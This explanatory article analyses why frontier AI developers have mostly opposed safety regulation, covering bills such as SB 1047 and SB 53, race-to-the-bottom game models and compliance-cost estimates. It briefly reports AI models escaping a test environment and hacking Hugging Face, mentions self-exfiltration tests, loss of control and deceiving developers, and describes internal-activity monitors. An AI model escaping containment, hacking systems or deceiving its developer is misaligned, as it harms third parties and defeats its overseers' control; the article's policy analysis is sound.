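# Why AI companies have mostly opposed safety regulation, and when they accept it

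## The companies, the rules in dispute and the kinds of promise

AI safety regulation is law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to guard against severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks without being told to, or becoming impossible for its developer to control. Only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train such models. Statutes usually identify them by the computation used to train a model (often more than 10^26 arithmetic operations) and by yearly revenue. Since 2023, legislators in Washington, several US states and the European Union have proposed or passed rules for them. The companies and their trade groups have fought most of the binding proposals, usually arguing that rules would slow national progress in AI. Some of the companies have also asked for rules, in public and under oath.

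The best-known request dates from 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would enact. According to the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any development effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release. One test, in SecurityWeek's report of the hearing, was whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, saw no need for a new agency and wanted the law to govern particular uses of AI rather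 than the technology.

By July 2024 California had a bill, SB 1047, that would require safety testing and yearly audits and create a state office to receive compliance certificates. It covered much of Altman's list at the state level. Yet Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, found that those pushing back included companies that had earlier called for regulation. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, pointed out that he hardly mentioned safety, after mentioning it dozens of times in 2023. OpenAI's position then shifted again. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and added that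 OpenAI now supported some state bills it had not endorsed before.

The cynical explanation for all this may be partly right, but the 2023 testimony was also narrower than its reputation. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licensing for the models of that day. He wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly systems that match people across most intellectual work, and he wanted to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. A firm gives up little by accepting a strict rule for systems nobody has built yet. SB 1047 would have covered the next generation of models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI was already developing. To predict how a company will respond to a bill, one therefore needs to know what the bill would make it do and who would decide whether it had done enough, as well as whether the company is "for regulation".

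### The companies and their allies

OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees including Dario Amodei, makes Claude and says that reducing severe AI risk is a main purpose. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has released many of its models with open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that make up a model and alter them. Meta cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded, so rules that hold developers responsible for later modifications burden Meta more than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes Grok. Microsoft also builds models, but it matters here mostly as a major investor in OpenAI and as a cloud company that sells access to other firms' models.

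Several of the most vocal opponents of AI safety regulation don't train frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups. In an open letter opposing SB 1047, it warned of a "chilling effect" on investment and small business. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, represents companies in every industry, most of which buy AI rather than build it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a technology trade group whose members include Google and Meta. A trade group can oppose a bill in its own name while its members keep quiet, so a company's dues may fund a position that differs from the one it states publicly.

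### Two pressures inside each firm

Safety concerns and competition both influence every one of these developers, so sorting them into safety-focused and competitive companies would be misleading. A company's description of itself is also weak evidence of how it will behave.

OpenAI is the best example of this mixture. In 2023 Altman described it as an unusual company, controlled by a nonprofit and committed to safety by its charter. By the summer of 2024, according to Goldman's 2025 article, half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. By May 2025 nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales. Altman was also defending a plan to turn the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter sets a public purpose beside profit, saying that OpenAI needed to raise capital. The departures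 fit poorly with Altman's 2023 description, but they do not prove on their own that safety work suffered, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

Anthropic, which sells products and raises outside capital like its rivals, stepped back from supporting SB 1047. Amodei said in June 2024 that the bill came too early and that industry should first reach a consensus around a "responsible scaling policy". This is Anthropic's name for its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Goldman, a reporter, guessed that the company may have feared for its own future models. Amodei's stated reason is a coherent view about timing, but it is also what one would expect from a firm that had already written such a policy and would have liked the law to follow it.

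The supposedly competitive firms are no easier to classify. Musk runs a company that is racing to build AI, but he said in 2023 that it could lead to "civilization destruction" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, publicly championed SB 1047. Google DeepMind and Meta both published safety frameworks before any US law required one. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the same voluntary safety accord with President Trump. If the two camps were real, it is hard to see why both would sign. A better guide to each firm's conduct is how much a given rule would burden it, compared with what it gains from being careful or looking careful.

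### What a rule can demand, from cheap to costly

The least demanding constraint is a duty to publish. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards follow, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. It must also publish a transparency report for each new model. It may redact trade secrets and publish the report on the day of release, so the reporting duty need not delay the release. *What is California's AI safety law*, from Brookings, describes the approach as structured transparency first, to build an evidence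 base for later regulation. The legislature noted in the bill's preamble that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law mostly adds staff work and leaves less room to be vague.

Incident reporting is slightly more burdensome for companies, because they have to report bad news to officials. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's servers, injured nobody and did modest damage, the incident would count only if the model had also deceived its own developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.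 In 2026 Lehane proposed going further by requiring companies to send victims prompt written notice when a model gets past their security during development or testing and reaches their protected data.

Whistleblower protection seems to place almost no burden on developers in a quiet year. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may go to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. If a company dismisses such an employee, who sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The developer loses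 sole control over what outsiders learn, since it writes its own incident reports but not its employees' complaints. Connecticut has a narrower law based on the same idea, which Tam discusses alongside California's in *United States*.

Independent audits give outsiders access to a company. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require them. From January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside party to audit its compliance every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explain. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

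The word "audit" covers two different jobs. An auditor can check whether a company did what its own framework promised, or judge whether those precautions are good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, contains both. Under the bill, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would undergo a yearly compliance check. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, would also retain a licensed verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also distinguishes compliance with a chosen framework from the adequacy of the safety practices themselves. Precautions count as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic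 risk, so a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could accept a good deal of risk and still pass.

Liability rules make a company pay for the damage its product causes. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether a person harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company. Altman said that the legal question was beyond him, then agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. SB 53 largely leaves liability for damage unaddressed. Its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under its main duties, and only the attorney general can collect them. A damages claim after a serious attack has no such cap. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists two federal bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let plaintiffs hold developers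 liable when AI agents hack into systems. How costly a liability rule looks next to other rules depends on what the company believes about its own product. A developer that believed its models were safe should mind open-ended liability less than a yearly audit, since it would pay for the audit every year but might never be sued.

Government power to block a release is the most expensive constraint, because it can take away the one thing a leading developer cannot buy back, which is time. Even here the versions differ a great deal:

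| Proposal | Who can stop a model | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing agency (2023) | A new agency | The developer lacks or loses a licence, or the model fails a test before release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; final orders lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, 2026) | The Department of Homeland Security | The system could cause catastrophic harm |
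| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

The third row is based on Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) and the last on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under a licence, a developer cannot release a model until an official approves it. Under the three 2026 proposals, the developer can release it unless an official acts in time, and under the FRONTIER Act the official must also justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one. Altman's 2023 plan was therefore stricter than the emergency power in any of them. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*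 (2026), OpenAI's requests to Congress in September 2026 included evaluation gates before deployment. However, the developer would operate those gates itself, whereas under a licence an official could block the release, and the federal requirements that Lehane listed that month do not include a licence.

### Who writes the standard

How tightly a precaution binds a company depends on who wrote it down and who can change it. A developer might, for example, promise to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons and to hold back any that could.

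No law enforces a voluntary commitment. A company that skips the promised test loses only reputation and perhaps some staff and customers. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and Trump has spoken of "self-policing".

California's SB 53 makes the promise firmer by requiring a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes. A developer that skips a test, or makes a materially false statement about having run it, could face a civil penalty. But the company still writes the framework, so it can raise the threshold for failure, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and release the model lawfully. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a duty change according to what rival developers do. A company that relaxes a safeguard under such a clause is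 following its own framework and so is presumably obeying the law.

If the government sets the standard, a company cannot lower it by rewriting its own document. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. OpenAI agreed with them, at least about the problem. Lehane had written a week earlier that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and that democratically accountable standards should replace that arrangement.

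No federal law of this kind existed by early December 2026, when AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what one should contain. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. A company that endorses the bill therefore does so before anyone knows how strict those requirements will be.

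## Why competing developers resist rules that cost them time

Fines and paperwork are small expenses for a company with billions in revenue. Time matters more, because a developer that spends a month on extra tests gives its rivals a month to catch up or pull ahead. Researchers have been modelling this pressure since at least 2013. Their models explain fairly easily why a developer might skimp on safety when no law stops it. It is harder to explain why the same developer would fight a law that slowed its rivals just as much.

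### Who gains from speed and who pays for accidents

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, describes the incentives. The first company to build a new kind of system can keep its methods secret, sign up customers who then find it a nuisance to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. Caution reduces that lead, because a careful developer tests for longer, delays a release when the results are bad and sometimes abandons a project. Caution costs money, and it also takes time if the same staff and computers could have produced a less constrained product sooner.

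An AI accident would mostly harm people other than the developer. A faulty model inside a power grid could hurt millions who never bought anything from the company that built it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and lawsuits are one way to make the responsible company pay for it. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so Askell and colleagues expect developers to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Customers can't fully correct this, since few of them can judge how safe a neural network is, and in 2019 developers had trouble measuring it too.

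Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, but they don't usually compete by cutting back on safety. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, liability and customer expectations already make them bear more of the cost of their failures. AI developers face weaker versions of all three, so each may cut back on safety to keep up with the others, even if all of them would prefer to be more careful. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed. Such problems can also benefit the public, as when companies in a price war lose profits but their customers pay less.

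### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

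A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk that its own AI causes a disaster, which matters only if it wins, with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

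The formula also shows why extra competitors are dangerous. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to be what causes the disaster, and it has less reason to hold back. Putting µ = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
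| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Better information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take them to stay ahead. Extra teams also add danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

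The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to what the others do, so the information result is not a case against transparency rules. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment and reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. Their model looks closer to the AI industry, where companies release new systems often and adjust to one another.

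A bigger gap in the 2013 model is that no team in it would have a reason to oppose a law requiring total safety from everyone. If all the teams slow down by the same amount, their ranking stays the same and the risk of disaster disappears. The model therefore explains why a developer will not slow down alone, but not why developers lobby against rules that would slow their rivals too. To explain that, it would have to assume that safeguards burden developers in ways besides slowing them down, and that developers expect other people to bear most of the harm from a disaster.

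### An invented example with two firms

Here is an invented example with both features, using numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Two firms share a market worth 100. If they develop at the same speed, each earns 50. If only one uses safeguards, it falls behind and earns 30 while its rival earns 70. Safeguards also cost 10 in staff and computing. Each firm that skips them imposes an expected loss of *a* on both firms, for instance through a scandal that puts customers off AI in general. Harm to everyone else does not enter the firms' accounts. One firm's payoff is then:

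| | Rival uses safeguards | Rival skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses safeguards** | 40 | 20 − *a* |
| **Firm skips safeguards** | 70 − *a* | 50 − 2*a* |

If the rival uses safeguards, the firm gets 40 by using them too or 70 − *a* by skipping them. If the rival skips them, the firm gets 20 − *a* by using them or 50 − 2*a* by skipping them. Skipping yields 30 − *a* more in both cases, so each firm will skip safeguards whenever *a* is below 30.

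In judging a binding law, the firm compares safeguards for both firms with safeguards for neither. It gets 40 with the law and 50 − 2*a* without it, so it prefers the law only if *a* is above 5. The law also needs a penalty larger than 30 − *a*, which is what a firm would gain by breaking it.

When *a* = 2, both firms skip safeguards without a law and get 46 each. With a law, they get 40 each. Both oppose the law because it would leave them worse off, but their opposition isn't evidence about whether the law is a good idea. The law reduces their combined payoff by 12, so it is worth having if it spares the public more than 12 in harm.

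When *a* = 15, both firms still skip safeguards without a law, and they get 20 each. A law requiring safeguards would give them 40 each, so both want one. Neither will adopt safeguards first, because a firm that did so alone would get 5. An informal agreement would not hold either, because a firm that broke it while its rival kept it would get 55. A company in this position can sincerely ask for regulation while refusing to do voluntarily what it wants the law to require, so its refusal is not good evidence that it is lying.

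The penalty has to exceed 28 in the first case and 15 in the second. Real penalties are much smaller. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) also reports. The law's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, so for a firm that earns 50 in the example, that maximum would come to at most 0.1. The comparison is a bit unfair to SB 53, because the law mostly makes developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves and because fines for multiple violations can add up. But a law that required expensive safeguards would need much larger fines or some other means of enforcement. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about industries that regulate themselves. The nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator backs it and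 can impose sanctions.

Firms start to want a law when *a* reaches 5, but they would use safeguards without one only when it reaches 30. The gap exists because a careful firm loses 20 in sales to its rival, and because a reckless firm ignores the loss it inflicts on its rival. If sales did not shift, each firm would skip safeguards only when *a* was below 10. If sales did shift but a reckless firm had to compensate its rival for that loss, the limit would be 15. With both changes, it would fall to 5.

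Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated the same two causes in a much larger model, which covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much of their computing power goes into making models more capable would stretch it to 69 months. Removing the contest for first place closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if that chance is 25%. When Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, the contest's share falls to 65% and 44%, respectively.

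These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to put half their computing power into research, so it makes up for whatever the model's other forces can't explain. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. Gan also finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

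#### Adding a foreign rival

Suppose the law doesn't apply to a foreign company, which can then take sales worth *L* from each of the two firms. Each firm gets 40 − *L* under the law, so it prefers the law only if *L* is below 2*a* − 10. The firms would accept losing up to 20 each to the foreign company at *a* = 15, but only up to 4 at *a* = 7.

At *a* = 2, they would oppose the law even if the foreign company did not exist. Its existence just gives them a more presentable argument. So when a company says it opposes a rule because of China, it would help to know whether the company would support the rule if China adopted it too.

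#### When one firm is already careful

Suppose now that one firm already uses safeguards, at *a* = 2, instead of both starting without them. Perhaps an accident frightened its managers. It gets 18 and its rival gets 68. A law would give each of them 40, so the careful firm would gain 22 and lobby for the law, while its rival would lose 28 and lobby against it. A firm that skips safeguards does no more damage than it did when both opposed the law, so the two disagree only because one of them already uses safeguards.

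OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI was already taking such measures by then, so a law would mainly change what its competitors had to do.

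This example doesn't show why OpenAI changed its position. The hack may have convinced its managers that accidents would hurt the company more than they had thought, which would be a rise in *a*. Or OpenAI may have liked a rule that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. OpenAI would have made the same request under any of the three explanations.

### What safeguards and compliance cost

In the example, safeguards cost a firm 10 directly, plus another 20 in lost sales if it is the only firm using them. Real figures are scarce, and most measure only the direct cost of complying with a law.

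The best evidence that safeguards themselves cause delays is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company said that securing the environments where it trains and tests models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had slowed some training, and many workloads for its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

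Monitoring was expensive as well. OpenAI now runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimated that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. It gave no total in dollars, and it had a reason to stress the expense because it wanted credit for its caution after a public failure. Still, OpenAI's main shortage is computing power, so it would notice a 20% overhead.

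Estimated compliance costs are far lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) examined the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would require five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, plus outside evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, compliance would cost roughly €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of about €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the share was 1.34%, because some costs don't shrink with the model.

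The Future Society wanted stricter rules and described its cost estimates as back-of-the-envelope calculations. More importantly, they leave out the cost of delay. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, a figure assumed here only to show scale, leaving a €2 billion model unused for one month costs about €17 million. This is about twelve times the cost of compliance, not counting any customers lost to a rival.

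Critics of regulation have not produced large estimates of the compliance work either. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) opposed an early version of the state's RAISE Act and complained that its supporters played down compliance costs. Rinehart asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even the highest estimate is less than one and a half full-time jobs. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, had said it would require few changes to what most AI companies already did.

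AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* also asked chatbots to estimate how many hours a proposed federal reporting rule would take. The official estimate for the first year was 333 hours, and the chatbots' answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. That spread suggests that asking chatbots is a weak method, but even 1,140 hours, more than three times the official estimate, would be trivial for a frontier developer.

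A dedicated regulator would cost more. A proposed ballot measure in California would have created a commission to oversee frontier AI companies, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover this cost. The office also said it was uncertain whether companies would change their investment decisions in response.

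When a bill lets an official hold back a model, the risk of delay explains the industry's opposition better than the paperwork does, since companies don't normally run lobbying campaigns to avoid hiring one or two people. Companies may also oppose bills that only require them to publish documents, because legislators can use those documents to justify stricter rules later.

It is also unclear how much caution delays a company. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power spent on research takes 22.1 months to finish instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the company's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. That could still decide who finishes first in a close race, but the order would not change if all the companies made the same cut.

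### Doubts about the race

Some of the pressure to race may come from mistaken beliefs. Askell and colleagues accept that being first is not always an advantage. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until regulations are clearer. Some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. A developer might also race only because it expects others to, in which case evidence that they will hold back could be enough to slow it down.

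Trust does not help in the two-firm example, because skipping safeguards benefits a firm whatever its rival does. Trust can help when recklessness is more dangerous to the reckless firm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of society's ability to make it safe. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, firms hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

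A simplified two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges. A player who always plays unsafely risks losing everything it would have won. If that risk is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both to play unsafely, and if it is above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to play safely. What each player expects of the other matters only between those thresholds. The thresholds come from the payoffs of one artificial game, but they suggest that trust between companies may do little until each thinks carelessness is quite likely to ruin it. Convincing a developer that an accident would badly hurt it looks more promising, because that raises *a* and helps whether or not the developer trusts its rivals.

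Another objection is that safety can attract customers. Businesses may pay more for a model that won't leak their data, and a developer with a reputation for care might win back the customers it loses by being slow. In the example, a firm that is the only one to use safeguards earns 30. At *a* = 2, its reputation would have to bring in more than 28 extra from its rival's customers to make safeguards worthwhile. That would give the slower firm more than half the market. At *a* = 15, it would need only a little over 15 extra. Safety can therefore pay for itself, but mainly when the firms already have a lot to lose from accidents.

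Buyers also have to be able to tell which models are safer. Independent audits could help them do that, which gives a careful company one reason to welcome audits. But customers pay for the kinds of safety that protect them. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that keeps its records private, but much less reason to pay extra to keep that model from helping a stranger build a biological weapon.

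Companies are also made up of people with different goals. Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of analysis that companies are driven only by profit, but say they don't find this plausible. Founders, investors and employees often care about how their products affect other people. Some of this concern now has legal force. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

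Directors with such a duty might accept a delay that shareholders would hate, but they might also hurry because they think humanity would be worse off if a careless rival got there first. Armstrong and colleagues model this as a rise in enmity, *e*. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Askell and colleagues expected motives other than profit to push companies towards caution in nearly every case. That is probably true of a wish not to hurt people, but not of a conviction that only one's own company can be trusted to develop AI safely.

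## The argument that safety rules slow national progress

When companies oppose safety rules in public, they seldom point to their own lost time. They more often argue that the whole country would fall behind. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety rules slow the developers that have to follow them.
2. Slower developers move away or fall behind.
3. Rivals abroad, chiefly in China, will not face the same delay.
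4. Losing the national lead would be worse than the risk that the rule reduces.

Almost any rule slows a developer a little, so the argument depends on how much time a particular rule takes, how big the country's lead is and what losing it would mean. In their letters opposing California's SB 1047, neither OpenAI nor the US Chamber of Commerce estimated how long the bill would delay a model.

### How companies made the case

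OpenAI (2024) objected to SB 1047 in a letter of 21 August to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Kwon mentioned China once, when he said that a clear federal framework would help the US keep its advantage. He took it for granted that the country had to protect its lead, and did not quite claim that losing it would be worse than the dangers the bill addressed.

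A day later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It called the requirements "premature" and worried most about their effect on small businesses and open-source models. Its version of the argument is about lost growth and does not mention China. The Chamber cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI would contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, but that figure covers the whole technology, and the Chamber did not estimate how much of it the bill would put at risk.

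By March 2025 China had become central to this argument. The Trump administration had asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan it was preparing, and TechTarget counted more than 8,700 submissions. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Google asked the government to preempt, or override, a "chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Just Security lists the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as another supporter of preemption.

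Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google and found that the companies did not all want the same things. Meta had not published one. The emphasis on China is weak evidence of what worried the companies, because the administration had just made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI, and anyone who wanted something from it had good reason to describe the request as a way to beat China. However, R1 was new, and ignoring it would have been strange.

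### Objecting to the rule or to the regulator

Much of this material is an objection to states making the rules. If each state writes its own law, a company may have to meet conflicting requirements even if every law is sensible. This "patchwork" argument is compatible with strict regulation by Congress, so one test of how seriously a company means it is whether the company would accept the same rule from Congress.

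OpenAI did not do well on this test at first. Kwon's letter named three federal bills that the company supported. As he described them, they would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and improve AI education. None would require a developer to test a model or delay its release. In 2025 Lehane proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between companies and the federal government. In return, companies would get relief from state rules on frontier model security, and he gave SB 1047 as an example. Replacing a binding state rule with a voluntary federal programme would solve the patchwork problem, but it would also remove the binding requirement. OpenAI's position became more consistent in September 2026, when Lehane asked for mandatory national requirements and urged states to converge on similar laws until Congress acted.

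The patchwork argument is strongest for companies that use AI rather than build it. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. He lists finance, healthcare, employment and education as affected sectors. A dentist's office that uses AI to sort job applications might well have to read several of these laws, but laws like SB 53 put no duties on it.

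Counts of state bills mix up these two kinds of law. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) put the year's total at 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted. The trade group took its numbers from a list last updated on 10 July 2025, so the 131 laws do not include California's SB 53, which was enacted in September.

### The $600 billion estimate

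In the same CCIA publication, Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, made the most specific claim about what state AI laws cost the country. He estimated that preempting them would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contractors. The federal government spends roughly $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Wagener assumed preemption would increase AI use among these contractors by 20%. CCIA had earlier found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, so he multiplied the two figures to get a 3% productivity gain and assumed the government would receive all of it as lower prices. He gave no evidence for the 20%, such as a comparison between states with many AI laws and states with few.

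The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener based this figure on *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, in which Arnon (2025) estimated for the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. That would add about $660 billion to GDP in 2035. The federal government collects about 17.3% of GDP in taxes, so it would receive an extra $114 billion that year. The extra revenue over all ten years adds up to $561 billion.

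But Arnon was comparing an economy with AI to an economy without it. Wagener's table presents the same 1.5% as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without. The calculation therefore attributes AI's entire effect on the economy by 2035 to preemption, which would be right only if nobody gained anything from AI while the states kept their laws. Wagener himself wrote only that without preemption adoption "would likely slow significantly", which is a much weaker claim.

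The $600 billion total depends on how much preemption is assumed to increase AI's benefits, and the estimate gives no basis for choosing one assumption over another. If the increase were 20%, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion rather than $561 billion, and the total would fall to about $151 billion. If it were 2%, the total would be about $15 billion.

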